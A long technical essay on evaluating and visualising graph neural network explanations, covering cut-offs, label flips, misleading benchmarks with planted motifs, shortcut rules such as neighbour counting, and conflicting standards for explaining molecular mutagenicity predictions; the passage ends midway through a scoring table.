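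The ranking of real explainers can also change with the number of edges shown. In *PAGE*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how often the target model gives the highlighted subgraph the same label as the full graph. They tested two explainers, GNNExplainer and Gem, on BA-Shapes, a synthetic graph with planted five-node houses. With five edges, GNNExplainer preserved the label in 67.6% of cases and Gem in 64.7%. With seven edges, Gem preserved it in 89.5% and GNNExplainer in 82.4%.

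*Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* compares GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on molecules, using a score that is higher when removing the explanation changes the prediction and keeping only the explanation preserves it. PGExplainer leads at 6 edges, the two tie at 8, GNNExplainer leads at 10, and PGExplainer leads again at 12. The gap never exceeds 0.016, so a figure at any one size could suggest a ranking that the scores barely support.

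Even the number of edges can be ambiguous. The same paper tested its own explainer on graphs that contain either a five-node ring or a five-node house. With a limit of six or eight edges, the explainer almost never captured the planted shape, but with ten it often did. A house has only six edges, so the lower limits should have been enough. They probably weren't because graph software often stores each edge twice, once in each direction, so a limit of ten allows only five lines in the picture.

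Using the same rule for every explainer does not make the explanations the same size. On Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, *BAGEL* reports a size of 108 for GNNExplainer's explanations, with the mean score as the threshold, and 45 for those from Zorro, which returns a hard mask and needs no threshold. For a different type of target model, the sizes were 39 and 33. Funke and colleagues, who developed Zorro, warn that the choice of conversion rule can bias an evaluation, especially when the graphs differ in size.

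Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, point out that raw importance scores are hard to compare across models because models differ in their scales and decision boundaries. They therefore apply common thresholding techniques and compare the resulting subgraphs. This puts the explanations in the same form, but each picture still depends on where the threshold falls among the scores. For toluene, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 changes nothing, but moving it from 0.55 to 0.65 removes four of the six ring bonds.

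### When the cut-off changes the prediction

Thresholding can also defeat the explainer's purpose. If toluene's scores came from a GNNExplainer mask, keeping only the top three bonds would delete three ring bonds that had carried messages at about 60% strength and restore the three remaining bonds to full strength. The target model may then predict a different class, which researchers call a label flip.

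*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* counted label flips on BA-Shapes, where the network predicts whether a node is at the top, shoulder or bottom of a house, or outside the houses. The final subgraph changed the predicted label in 19% of cases for GNNExplainer, 39% for CF-GNNExplainer and 18% for PGExplainer. The rate varied widely between types of node. For nodes at the top of a house, 66% of GNNExplainer's subgraphs flipped the label after the researchers cut them to six edges.

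The figure for CF-GNNExplainer means something different because this method searches for the smallest set of edges whose removal changes the prediction. Its objective does not require those edges to reproduce the prediction on their own. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer do look for subgraphs that preserve the prediction, so for them a flip means that the highlighted edges no longer meet the criterion used to select them. The edges may still be relevant, since a network can behave erratically when its input is a fragment unlike anything in its training data.

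The same paper measured recall, the share of the planted motif's edges that appear in the final subgraph. For GNNExplainer, recall rose sharply when the researchers kept 20 edges instead of six:

| Node explained | Recall, 6 edges | Recall, 20 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Top of a house | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Shoulder of a house | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Bottom of a house | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Part of a six-node cycle | 0.52 | 0.97 |

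A house has six edges, so a recall of 0.65 means that about four of them appear in the drawing. A 20-edge drawing shows almost the whole house, but also at least 14 edges that do not belong to it. Recall cannot fall as the subgraph grows, so a reader who sees only the larger drawing may credit the explainer with finding a house that appears only because so many edges were included.

The paper recommends checking every final subgraph for a label flip and moving on to the next-best explanation if one occurs. This makes the pictures more trustworthy, but the absence of flips then doesn't show how well the explainer performed, because the researcher has discarded every subgraph that flipped the label. Researchers can avoid this by reporting in the figure how many explanations they replaced.

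### When the answer determines the size

On synthetic graphs, researchers know how many edges the planted motif has and often use this number as the cut-off. Ying and colleagues set GNNExplainer's subgraph size to the size of the correct explanation on synthetic graphs, and to 10 on real ones.

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* objects that keeping exactly as many edges as the true explanation has leaks information about the answer into the evaluation. A method that scores edges has to determine both which edges matter most and how many to keep. Suppose it ranks the six edges of a house first, followed by 40 other edges with almost the same scores. If the researcher keeps exactly six, the picture shows a perfect house, but a researcher who didn't know about the house would have no reason to stop there.

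The leak can also be less direct. Qiu and colleagues tested several explanation sizes on synthetic graphs, all of at least five edges, because smaller explanations could not cover the planted motifs. This range is sensible for recovering a known motif, but it prevents testing whether the network needs only part of the motif.

On real graphs, a fixed size of 10 can also force a picture to include edges the network did not use. A nitro group and its link to a carbon ring make up three bonds. If a network relied only on this group, a ten-edge picture would have to include at least seven more bonds, and the adjoining ring would supply six of them. The picture would then show a carbon ring with a nitro group, which is what chemists expect in a mutagenic molecule. The published GNNExplainer figure may not have come about this way, but readers cannot rule it out from the picture alone.

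Ten edges also cover very different shares of different graphs. They make up roughly a third of an average molecule in the mutagenicity dataset, but only a tiny part of a large discussion thread.

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* proposes avoiding the leak by searching for the best threshold on a separate set of examples. If "best" means the closest match to planted motifs, the true explanations must still be known for those examples, though not for the graphs in the figure. Real graphs have no planted motifs, so the threshold must be chosen by another criterion, such as which one gives the smallest subgraphs that usually preserve the prediction.

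### Keeping one connected piece

The connectedness filter that Ying and colleagues applied to their figures also affects the size of the picture. They kept the connected piece containing the explained node or, when explaining a prediction for a whole graph, the largest connected piece. They looked for the highest threshold at which this piece reached the required size, and included all edges with tied scores.

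On toluene, this procedure returns four edges when we ask for three. The top three bonds form two separate pieces, one with two edges and one with a single edge, so neither is big enough. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.61 adds the bond between them, producing a chain of four edges. In larger graphs, the filter can include a low-scoring edge because it touches the main piece, while leaving out a higher-scoring edge elsewhere.

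The GNNExplainer paper defines the size setting inconsistently. It introduces the setting as a maximum number of nodes, then treats it as a number of edges, and in the appendix uses it as a minimum size. Someone trying to reproduce the figures could get a different picture depending on which description they follow.

Leaving out the filter also has a drawback for methods that score edges separately. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* keeps the top-scoring edges of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer even if they are scattered, while SubgraphX and the paper's own method return only connected subgraphs. The paper cautions that this lowers the edge-scoring methods' results on all three of its measures. The score for whether an explanation contains a familiar motif falls most, because scattered edges cannot form one.

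Converting edges to nodes can also make an explanation look more connected. To compare GNNExplainer and PGExplainer with SubgraphX, Yuan and colleagues selected every node at the end of an important edge. In toluene, the top three bonds touch five of the ring's atoms. If the figure draws every bond between those atoms, it includes a fourth bond that joins the two pieces, although the explainer did not rank that bond among the top three.

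### Layout, colour and opacity

A graph records which nodes are connected but not where to put them on the page. *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Habibi, Baghershahi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the same subgraph can look different from one drawing to the next, which makes explanations hard to compare by eye. For example, a ring of six edges can appear as a hexagon in one panel and a tangle of crossing lines in another.

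Many tools use a force-directed layout, which treats edges as springs and makes nodes repel each other until the arrangement settles. If a researcher runs it separately on each explainer's subgraph, the same node can appear in a different place in every panel. Laying out the full graph once and reusing those positions is better because only the highlighting then differs. For molecules, chemists' standard structural drawings serve the same purpose and make functional groups easier to recognise.

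The best layout also depends on the question. *Visualizing Graph Neural Networks with CorGIE* (2021) presents a tool that arranges a node's neighbours by how many steps away they are, much as a network gathers information layer by layer. Readers can then easily see whether a highlighted node is close enough to affect the prediction. But this layout can separate the nodes of a ring or house shape if they lie at different distances, so a reader looking for familiar shapes may miss it.

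Opacity and line thickness can show the scores without a cut-off. Habibi and colleagues built a virtual-reality prototype in which an edge's thickness and transparency depend on its explanation score, for a network that predicts economic hardship in Chicago neighbourhoods. Drawn this way, toluene would have two dark bonds, four medium ones and one faint one. The reader would see that the 0.62 and 0.61 bonds are almost equal, but would have to decide whether the four medium bonds are part of the explanation.

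The colour scale can also mislead readers. If an explainer gives every edge a score between 0.50 and 0.53, it barely distinguishes between them, but the differences will look large if the plotting software stretches each picture's scores over the full range from white to black. A common scale for all panels avoids this only if the explainers' scores measure the same quantity. Gradients and mask weights are different quantities, so ranks may be fairer than raw scores in a side-by-side figure.

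Colour can also draw attention to parts that no explainer selected. Chemists usually draw oxygen in red, so a nitro group stands out even when its bonds are grey. In Ying and colleagues' molecular figure, colour shows the type of atom, while Qiu and colleagues draw selected edges in black and the rest in grey. It helps to mark the input and the explanation in different ways, such as colour for atoms and line thickness for importance.

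### Choosing which graphs to show

Ying and colleagues call the explanations in their figures "exemplar" but do not say how they chose them. One or two examples can show what an explainer's output looks like, but they are weak evidence that one explainer works better than another.

Suppose explainer A produces a convincing picture for 20% of molecules and explainer B for 30%, independently of each other. A will then succeed and B fail on 14% of molecules. In the mutagenicity dataset, which has 4,337 molecules, a researcher could choose any of about 600 to make the worse explainer look better.

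Qiu and colleagues show three mutagenic molecules and conclude that their explainer, PAGE, best reflects the target model's behaviour. On the Mutagenicity dataset, however, the best explainer depended on how much of the graph the explanations kept. When they kept half, PAGE preserved the predicted label in 63.5% of cases, compared with 65.0% for GNNExplainer and 66.4% for Gem. PAGE led when they kept 90%, with 83.4%.

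Random selection prevents researchers from picking favourable cases, but the sample also has to be large enough. If an explainer fails on one graph in five, three random examples will show no failures about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). With 14 examples, the chance drops below 5%. Researchers can put a few examples in the main text and the rest in an appendix, as long as they choose them all before seeing the explanations.

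A simple random sample can still miss rare but important cases. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the graphs into groups and drawing at random from each. Useful groups include:

- each predicted class
- correct and incorrect predictions
- small and large graphs
- different positions within a motif, given how many more labels flipped for the tops of houses

Incorrect predictions should have their own group because they are often the ones people most want explained. In *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, the network misclassifies 38 of 188 molecules in one dataset, so ten random examples would include about two errors. The figure should show each group's share of the data, so that readers do not infer the normal error rate from a deliberately large group of errors.

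Interactive tools can help researchers find such groups. *GNNLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for examining a network's mistakes. Users can, for example, select all misclassified nodes with few neighbours and see where they lie in the graph. Each node's symbol shows its true label and the predictions of three models: the full network, a version that uses only the graph's structure and one that uses only the node features. If the features-only model makes the same mistake as the full network, an explanation that highlights edges may miss the cause.

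*Preserve, Promote, or Attack?* (2021) presents GNNViz, a tool for browsing a dataset and switching between kinds of explanation. One mode searches for a simpler graph that preserves the prediction, and another searches for changes that would overturn it. Browsing helps users notice patterns, but it also makes it easy to find a flattering example. A pattern found this way needs testing on graphs the researcher has not yet looked at.

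### What a figure should disclose

A subgraph alone gives readers little to check. *Reimagining GNN Explanations with ideas from Tabular Data* (2021) contrasts GNNExplainer's output with that of Anchors, a tabular-data method that shows the input, the prediction and a rule with its accuracy. The paper suggests combining this kind of rule with a drawing of the graph.

Qiu and colleagues' molecular figure partly does this by printing the target model's probability of "mutagenic" under each molecule and each highlighted subgraph. In one example, the explainer OrphicX missed an NH₂ group, and the printed probability shows that the target model no longer classified the subgraph as mutagenic. Without that number, readers would have had to judge the omission from their own knowledge of chemistry.

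To make a comparison possible to check, the figure or its caption should include:

- the cut-off rule, the number of edges kept and whether each edge counts once or twice
- any filtering by connectedness, treatment of ties or conversion from edges to nodes
- the meaning of colours and line widths, and whether all panels share a scale
- how the researcher chose the graphs, and from how many
- the true label, and the target model's prediction for the full graph and for the highlighted subgraph alone

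How the researcher removed the other edges also matters. *GInX-Eval* (2023) tested this on molecules by removing 90% of the edges, starting with those in the ground-truth explanation, and then fine-tuning the model. Accuracy fell by 28% when the edges were deleted, but by only 10% when their weights were set to zero, which suggests the model could still learn from the zero-weight edges.

The figure should show each example at several cut-offs, such as 5, 10 and 20 edges, with the prediction beside each drawing. A ring that appears at a low cut-off and stays distinct as edges are added is stronger evidence about the explainer's ranking than one visible only at six edges. The caption of a toluene panel might be: "Top 3 of 7 bonds, no connectedness filter. Probability of the predicted class: 0.94 for the full molecule, 0.41 for the highlighted bonds. Chosen at random from 38 misclassified molecules."

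## Reading explanations of synthetic graphs with planted patterns

Researchers make these synthetic graphs by planting a small pattern, called a motif, in a random graph and assigning labels based on it. They therefore know what explanation to expect before running any explainer, and can easily see whether the highlighted edges form, for example, a house or a ring. But the target model may have learned a different rule from the one used to assign the labels.

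### Five common datasets

Ying and colleagues built four datasets to test GNNExplainer, and Luo and colleagues added a fifth, BA-2Motifs. "BA" stands for Barabási–Albert, a way of growing a random graph in which new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many neighbours.

| Dataset | Base graph | Planted motif | What the label depends on | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | One BA graph of 300 nodes | 80 houses | Position in a house, or outside (4 classes) | 700 |
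| BA-Community | Two BA-Shapes graphs | 160 houses | Position and community (8 classes) | 1,400 |
| Tree-Cycles | Binary tree | Six-node rings | In a ring or in the tree (2 classes) | 871 |
| Tree-Grid | Binary tree | 80 three-by-three grids | In a grid or in the tree (2 classes) | 1,231 |
| BA-2Motifs | 1,000 small BA graphs | A house or a five-node ring in each | Which motif the graph contains (2 classes) | 25 per graph |

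A house is a square with a triangular roof. Ying and colleagues also add random edges to BA-Shapes, one for every ten nodes. Only BA-Community has informative node features, drawn from a different distribution in each community. In the other datasets, the network can use only the connections between nodes.

The published descriptions don't always match the data. Ying and colleagues describe 80 rings in Tree-Cycles, which would bring the 511-node tree to 991 nodes. Luo and colleagues list 871 nodes, which matches 60 rings. For BA-2Motifs, Luo and colleagues give 800 graphs in their text but 1,000 in their table. Rebuilding these datasets from the text may therefore produce different graphs from those used in the published figures.

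### How papers read the pictures

Readers usually judge the explainer that highlights the whole motif to be the best. Ying and colleagues show examples in which GNNExplainer finds the house, the ring and the grid while the gradient and attention methods do not. Luo and colleagues draw one example per dataset, with as many edges in bold as the motif contains. In their figure, PGExplainer identifies whole motifs and GNNExplainer leaves out some edges.

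GNNExplainer therefore succeeds in the first paper's figure but falls short in the second's, though both use the same kinds of graph. The figures show so few examples that a different choice of node or a different starting point for GNNExplainer's search could explain the difference.

Both papers also measure accuracy over many predictions. They treat the edges inside the motif as correct and check how well each explainer's scores rank those edges above the others. On this measure, GNNExplainer beat the alternatives by 17.1% on average in its own paper, and PGExplainer later beat GNNExplainer by up to 13.0% on node classification and 24.7% on graph classification.

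Luo and colleagues use the AUC described earlier, the ROC AUC, which can be high even when the picture is useless. Suppose 600 edges can affect a prediction and six of them form the house. If an explainer ranks 30 other edges first and the six house edges next, a random house edge still outranks a random other edge 95% of the time, so the ROC AUC is 0.95. But a drawing of the top six edges contains none of the house edges. The area under the precision-recall curve is much stricter because it depends on the share of top-ranked edges that belong to the house. In this example, it is about 0.10.

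*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* calculated both measures for GNNExplainer and found that they differed by up to 47 percentage points. The precision-recall measure better indicates what a reader will see, since a drawing shows only the top of the ranking.

### Whether the network needs the whole house

The same paper tested whether the planted house is the correct explanation. It used entropy, the measure of uncertainty that GNNExplainer is designed to minimise. Suppose the network labels a node "top" with a probability of 0.97 given the full house and 0.96 given only the triangle, with the remaining probability on one other label. The entropy is 0.13 for the full house and 0.17 for the triangle, compared with 0.69 for an even split between two labels, so the rest of the house removes very little uncertainty.

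This test produced the finding, mentioned earlier, that a triangle or a square often predicts the label about as well as the whole house. To address this, the paper uses a motif search, which looks for patterns that suffice for a prediction instead of assuming that the planted one is the answer. An explanation that shows only a triangle looks half finished because it has three of the house's six edges, but those three may be enough for the network to predict the label.

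However, a sufficient triangle doesn't prove that the network relied on it when given the whole house. Zhao, Luo and colleagues point out in *On Consistency in Graph Neural Network Interpretation* that a network can process two inputs differently and still give the same output. The entropy test can show that the network doesn't need the whole house, but not which part it used.

In BA-2Motifs, for example, graphs in one class contain a five-node ring, and graphs in the other contain a house, which is the same ring with one extra edge across it. A network could classify every graph correctly by detecting the whole house, the triangle that the extra edge creates, or some other trace of that edge.

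### Four ways a planted answer can mislead

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) sets out several pitfalls in comparing explanations with planted motifs. Chaszczewicz describes four of them.

The first difficulty is that a network can treat one class as the default. A network trained on BA-2Motifs might start from a score of −2, which means "ring", and add 5 if it detects a house. For a graph that contains a ring, the score stays at −2, and it would stay there even if the ring were missing. No edge counts as evidence for the prediction, so the most accurate picture would highlight nothing. But if the figure always shows the top five edges, every explainer has to highlight something, and the one that happens to highlight the ring looks best. BA-Shapes has a similar difficulty with its 300 base nodes, which belong to no motif.

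The triangle illustrates the problem of redundant evidence. When part of the motif is enough to determine the network's prediction, the remaining edges don't change that prediction. An explainer that correctly leaves those edges out then gets a lower score because the house is incomplete.

Some benchmarks also have trivial explanations, which score well without using the target model. In BA-Shapes, every node of a house lies within two steps of every other, so highlighting the edges nearest to the explained node recovers much of the house. In BA-2Motifs, a graph with a planted ring has 25 nodes and 25 edges, so the ring is its only loop. The base graph is therefore a tree, and a program that highlights every edge on a loop would recover the house or ring perfectly.

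*GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for evaluating explainers, included simple baselines such as PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often a random walk would visit them. According to Chaszczewicz, these baselines almost always beat the purpose-built explainers on the original synthetic datasets.

The last pitfall is a poorly trained or misaligned network. If a network classifies only 60% of nodes correctly, it may not have learned to recognise a house, and an explainer that fails to show one may be right. Even an accurate network's design can force it to process edges outside the motif. Suppose each node averages its neighbours' messages, and a house node has two neighbours in the house and one in the base graph. The message from the base graph then makes up a third of the average, so an accurate explanation should include that edge even though it isn't part of the house.

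Trivial explanations raise the scores of explainers that ignore the network, while the other pitfalls can lower the scores of explainers that describe the network correctly. High and low scores against the planted motif are therefore equally hard to interpret.

### A second rule that fits every label

Redundant evidence still lies inside the motif. In 2024, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a rule that doesn't require the network to recognise a motif at all. They trained three kinds of network on four synthetic datasets:

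- BA-2Motifs, with a house or a five-node ring
- BA2grid, with a three-by-three grid or no motif
- GridHouse, with both a grid and a house or only one of them
- HouseColors, with a green house or a blue one

Every network reached 100% accuracy on every dataset. But on the first three, a classifier could do equally well by comparing the average number of neighbours per node with a threshold. In BA-2Motifs, every graph with a ring has 25 nodes and 25 edges, so its nodes have exactly 2 neighbours on average. Graphs with a house have one more edge, which raises the average to 2.08. In HouseColors, the averages run from 2.03 to 2.35 in both classes, so the shortcut doesn't work.

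The researchers then asked which rule each network had learned. They took nodes with more than three neighbours as the expected explanation under the second rule, because these nodes raise the average. They compared the explainers' node scores with each rule, using ROC AUC. One explainer was Integrated Gradients, and the other was CAM, which reads off how much each node adds to the network's output. The results for BA-2Motifs were:

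| Network | Explainer | Match with planted motif | Match with neighbour-count rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | CAM | 0.769 | 1.0 |
| GESN | Integrated Gradients | 0.776 | 1.0 |
| GIN | CAM | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GIN | Integrated Gradients | 1.0 | 0.412 |
| GraphConv | CAM | 0.843 | 0.965 |
| GraphConv | Integrated Gradients | 0.893 | 0.958 |

GESN repeats a single layer with fixed, untrained weights, while GIN and GraphConv train a separate layer for each round of message passing. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned the neighbour-count rule and that the other two mostly learned the planted one. The evidence for GESN is strong, because its scores rise to 1.0 with CAM on all three datasets that have the shortcut. Their conclusion about GraphConv has weaker support, since its explanations on BA-2Motifs match the neighbour-count rule better than the planted motif with both explainers.

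Integrated Gradients is also less reliable than CAM here. According to the paper, gradients tend to favour nodes with many neighbours anyway when the node features carry no information, as in these three datasets. On GridHouse, Integrated Gradients matched the neighbour-count rule perfectly for both GIN and GraphConv, whereas CAM matched the planted rule better than the neighbour-count rule.

The researchers set aside a third explainer, GNNExplainer, because its scores against the planted motif were often close to those of random guesses. They took low scores from the other explainers as a sign of a different rule, but low scores from GNNExplainer as a sign that it was unreliable. They may be right, but they do not report GNNExplainer's scores against the second rule, which would have helped to distinguish these two possibilities.

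The finding means that a picture can miss the motif for at least two reasons. The explainer may have failed, or the network may not rely on the motif. A faithful picture of GESN on BA-2Motifs would highlight well-connected nodes wherever they are, often far from the house. In a side-by-side figure it would look like noise, and a reader would probably prefer an explainer that highlighted the house. If the same explainer highlights the house for GIN and scattered hubs for GESN, the difference may come from the networks. A comparison based on only one network can't reveal this, and according to *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, most earlier benchmark studies tested only one.

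### Checking the network before judging the explainer

Planted graphs can still be useful. Faber and colleagues recommend synthetic graphs as long as researchers design them to avoid the pitfalls. Funke and colleagues compare collecting a true explanation to asking the trained model what it was thinking, which is impossible, and they treat planted graphs as one of several imperfect substitutes.

Some evidence suggests that networks often use the planted motifs, at least in part. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored explainers on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a molecular dataset. One score measured how well they recovered the expected motif. The other did not use the motif, and measured whether the prediction stayed the same when only the explanation was kept and changed when the explanation was removed. The two scores ranked the explainers in much the same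 order. If the networks had ignored the motifs, we would not expect explainers that found them to do well on the second score. But the agreement can't show that the networks used the whole motif, because an explanation that highlights a house also includes the triangle inside it, which may be all the network used. Scores based on removing edges also have their own problems.

A more direct check is to alter the graph so that the possible rules give different answers, as McCloskey and colleagues did with molecules. BA-2Motifs suits this well. Starting from a graph with a ring, a researcher can add one edge in three different places and see whether the network switches its answer from "ring" to "house":

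| Where the new edge goes | Network that needs the whole house | Network that looks for a triangle | Network that counts edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the ring | Switches | Switches | Switches |
| In the base graph, closing a triangle | Stays | Switches | Switches |
| In the base graph, closing a longer loop | Stays | Stays | Switches |

The second and third alterations produce graphs with two separate loops, which were absent from the training data, so one surprising output is weak evidence. The same output across a few hundred graphs would be much more convincing. If the network's behavior matches the predictions in the first column, the planted house is a fair reference for graphs labelled "house", and a picture that misses it counts against the explainer. Each network needs its own check because two equally accurate networks can follow different rules.

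### Redesigned benchmarks

Faber and colleagues proposed three replacement datasets, named infection, community and saturation in the code released with *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. The code uses saturation to test negative evidence, meaning evidence against a class. Chaszczewicz reports that gradient-based methods gave mixed results on these datasets, that GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer did poorly, and that no method mastered all three. Both explainers' own papers had reported high accuracy on the older graphs.

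*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) presents a more flexible program, ShapeGGen, which generates synthetic graphs together with their expected explanations. Users can vary the graph size, the motif size, the number of informative node features and whether connected nodes tend to share a label. The aim is to avoid redundant and trivial explanations while imitating different kinds of real data.

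Their accuracy score also allows for more than one correct answer. It compares the highlighted parts with each valid explanation and keeps the best match:

$$\text{GEA} = \max_{M^g \in \zeta} \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

ζ is the set of valid explanations and M^g is one of them. TP counts the highlighted parts that belong to it, FP the highlighted parts that don't, and FN the parts that the explainer missed. If an explainer highlights the three nodes of the triangle and the only valid answer is the five-node house, it scores 3/5 = 0.6. If the triangle is also on the list, it scores 1. This solves the problem of redundant evidence only when the researcher knows which alternatives to list. Nobody would have listed the well-connected nodes of BA-2Motifs before someone noticed the second rule.

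Researchers tested eight explainers on ShapeGGen's graphs. SubgraphX was the most accurate on average, but none performed well on every measure. The researchers also kept only the parts of the graph each explainer selected and measured how far the network's predictions moved, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. The average was 0.75 when the planted motif was a house and about 60% lower when it was a triangle, which is smaller. An explainer that looks convincing on a small motif may therefore do much worse on a larger one. However, part of the gap could come from always keeping the top 25% of the graph, regardless of the motif's size.

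The ranking also did not hold on real data. Chaszczewicz notes that gradient-based methods ranked first when Agarwal and colleagues moved from ShapeGGen to three real-world datasets. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* tested twelve explainers on eight network designs and six purpose-built datasets. The best explainer again depended on both the dataset and the network.

ShapeGGen controls the data but not what a network learns from them. Agarwal and colleagues accept this in principle, warning that a trained network may use only one of several valid rationales, or an entirely different one, and that comparing its explanations with the expected one is then incorrect. A better generator makes shortcuts less likely, but the network still needs to be checked.

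### How recent papers use planted motifs

Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025) look for motifs in real graphs instead of planting them in random ones. In *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks*, they argue that the usual synthetic datasets are too easy and make explainers seem more capable than they are. Their method searches a real collection of molecules for a substructure that separates the classes, then keeps only the molecules for which that substructure determines the label. The substructure serves as the correct explanation. The resulting suite, OpenGraphXAI, has 15 datasets drawn from 11 molecular collections, and the code can generate more than 2,000 others.

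The search uses Weisfeiler–Leman colouring, a procedure that repeatedly gives each node a new colour based on the colours of its neighbours. A standard message-passing network can't distinguish two nodes that this procedure gives the same colour. A suitable network can therefore learn any substructure found this way. This rules out one kind of misalignment, in which the network can't learn the correct explanation. The trained network may still not have learned that substructure, and the paper's abstract calls the motifs "proxy" explanations. The evaluation procedure requires high test accuracy before the explainers run, but three of the paper's authors had already shown that networks with perfect accuracy can follow different rules.

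Other recent work has changed what it calls the score. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) uses "plausibility" for the recovery of a planted pattern and treats faithfulness as a separate property. Its own network, AMIGA, is built so that the contributions of individual nodes add up exactly to the prediction, and the paper bases its case for faithfulness on this. It measures plausibility on two synthetic datasets, where the task is to predict a number instead of a class:

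| Network and explainer | BA-Reg 1 | BA-Reg 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AMIGA, own explanation | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GIN with GNNExplainer | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| GIN with Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.22 |

The comparison between explainers is still unfair with the new label, because AMIGA explains its own predictions while the other two explain GIN's. GIN was also less accurate, with an average error of 108.4 on BA-Reg 1 and 0.17 on BA-Reg 2, compared with 4.2 and 0.01 for AMIGA. The other two explainers may therefore score lower because GIN learned the pattern less well, which is the last of Faber and colleagues' pitfalls.

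## Reading explanations of molecules

Molecules are the most popular real-world test for graph explainers, partly because they are easy to look at. A typical molecule in the usual datasets has 18 to 30 atoms, so it fits in a small panel, and there is a standard way of drawing it. Chemists also know a good deal about which groups of atoms give a molecule its properties, so a reader can compare the highlighted atoms with known chemistry, much as they can compare an explanation of a synthetic graph with the planted house motif.

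Unlike synthetic graphs, molecules contain no planted pattern to check an explanation against. The usual task is to predict whether a compound is mutagenic, meaning it causes mutations in DNA. Researchers who start from the same chemistry still disagree about what a correct explanation would highlight.

### Two datasets called MUTAG

The labels come from laboratory tests on the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. Yuan and colleagues describe MUTAG as a set of 188 molecules with about 18 atoms each. Ying and colleagues use the same name for a set of 4,337 molecules with about 30 atoms each, as do Luo and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues call their dataset MUTAG when they introduce it and Mutagenicity when they report results. *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) gives a third size for MUTAG, about 1,800 molecules.

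The set of 188 molecules comes from a 1991 article by Debnath and colleagues, and the set of 4,337 from a 2005 study by Kazius, McGuire and Bursi. Ying and colleagues cite the 1991 article for the larger set, which adds to the confusion. Calling the small set MUTAG and the large one Mutagenicity would be clearest.

The mix-up matters because the same picture can mean different things in the two datasets. The 1991 article covers only "aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds", so every molecule in MUTAG has both a ring and a nitro group (NO₂), and a network can't separate the classes by checking for either one. The article relates mutagenicity to the molecules' orbital energies and to how strongly they repel water, both of which depend on the whole molecule. In Mutagenicity, only some molecules have a nitro group, so its presence can help predict the label.

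Mutagenicity includes hydrogen atoms as nodes and MUTAG leaves them out, so an amino group (NH₂) is three nodes in Mutagenicity and one in MUTAG.

### What each paper counted as correct

Ying and colleagues credited GNNExplainer with finding a carbon ring, an amino group and a nitro group. They faulted the gradient and attention methods for missing the ring.

A year later, Luo and colleagues began with the same chemistry but noticed that mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules both contain carbon rings. They concluded that rings are "not discriminative" and treated them as background, like the random graph around a planted house. Only the amino and nitro groups counted as ground truth. By this standard, a GNNExplainer picture that showed the rings and part of a nitro group was a failure.

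Yuan and colleagues then returned to rings, setting out to check whether the explanations matched carbon rings and nitro groups. They praised SubgraphX for precisely identifying the rings. Yu and Gao (2022), in *MotifExplainer*, followed Luo and colleagues in taking the two chemical groups as ground truth. Qiu and colleagues wanted explanations to include the complete ring and the nitro group attached to it.

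| Paper | Dataset | Carbon ring | Chemical groups | Preferred explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Mutagenicity | Correct | NH₂ and NO₂ correct | GNNExplainer |
| Luo and colleagues | Mutagenicity | Irrelevant | NH₂ and NO₂ correct | PGExplainer |
| Yuan and colleagues | MUTAG | Correct | NO₂ correct | SubgraphX |
| Yu and Gao | Mutagenicity | Irrelevant | NH₂ and NO₂ correct | MotifExplainer |
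| Qiu and colleagues | Mutagenicity | Correct if complete | NO₂ correct if attached to the ring | PAGE |

In all five papers, the preferred explainer was the one the paper introduced. This doesn't mean that the researchers chose a standard to suit their method, but there are several standards, and almost any tidy picture of a molecule will satisfy one of them. Two of the papers express doubts about judging by eye. Yuan and colleagues warn that human evaluations may be inaccurate without ground truth, and Yu and Gao call such assessments "not entirely dependable".

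A ring can't determine the label by itself if both classes contain rings, as Luo and colleagues argue, but it can still matter in combination with something else. Suppose a compound is mutagenic only if it has a nitro group attached to a ring. Some non-mutagenic molecules will then have a ring without a nitro group, and others a nitro group without a ring. Each part occurs in both classes, yet removing either from a mutagenic molecule changes its label. In MUTAG, where every molecule has a nitro group, the argument against rings would also apply to nitro groups.

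An explanation could also reasonably highlight the bond that joins the ring to the nitro group. If the network relies on the combination of the two, cutting this bond may be the smallest change that overturns the prediction.

### One molecule under four standards

The molecule 4-nitrotoluene is toluene with a nitro group on the opposite side of the ring. Without hydrogens it has ten bonds: six in the ring, one to the extra carbon, one joining the ring to the nitrogen, and two between the nitrogen and its oxygens. Suppose a network predicts that it is mutagenic, and three explainers return these pictures:

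- Explainer A highlights the six ring bonds.
- Explainer B highlights the joining bond and the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds.
- Explainer C highlights four ring bonds, the joining bond and the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds.

We can score each picture by dividing the number of bonds it shares with the standard by the number of bonds that appear in either.

| Standard | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1.00 | 0 | 0.44 |
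| Nitro group | 0 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Ring with nitro group attached | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Joining bond | 0 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

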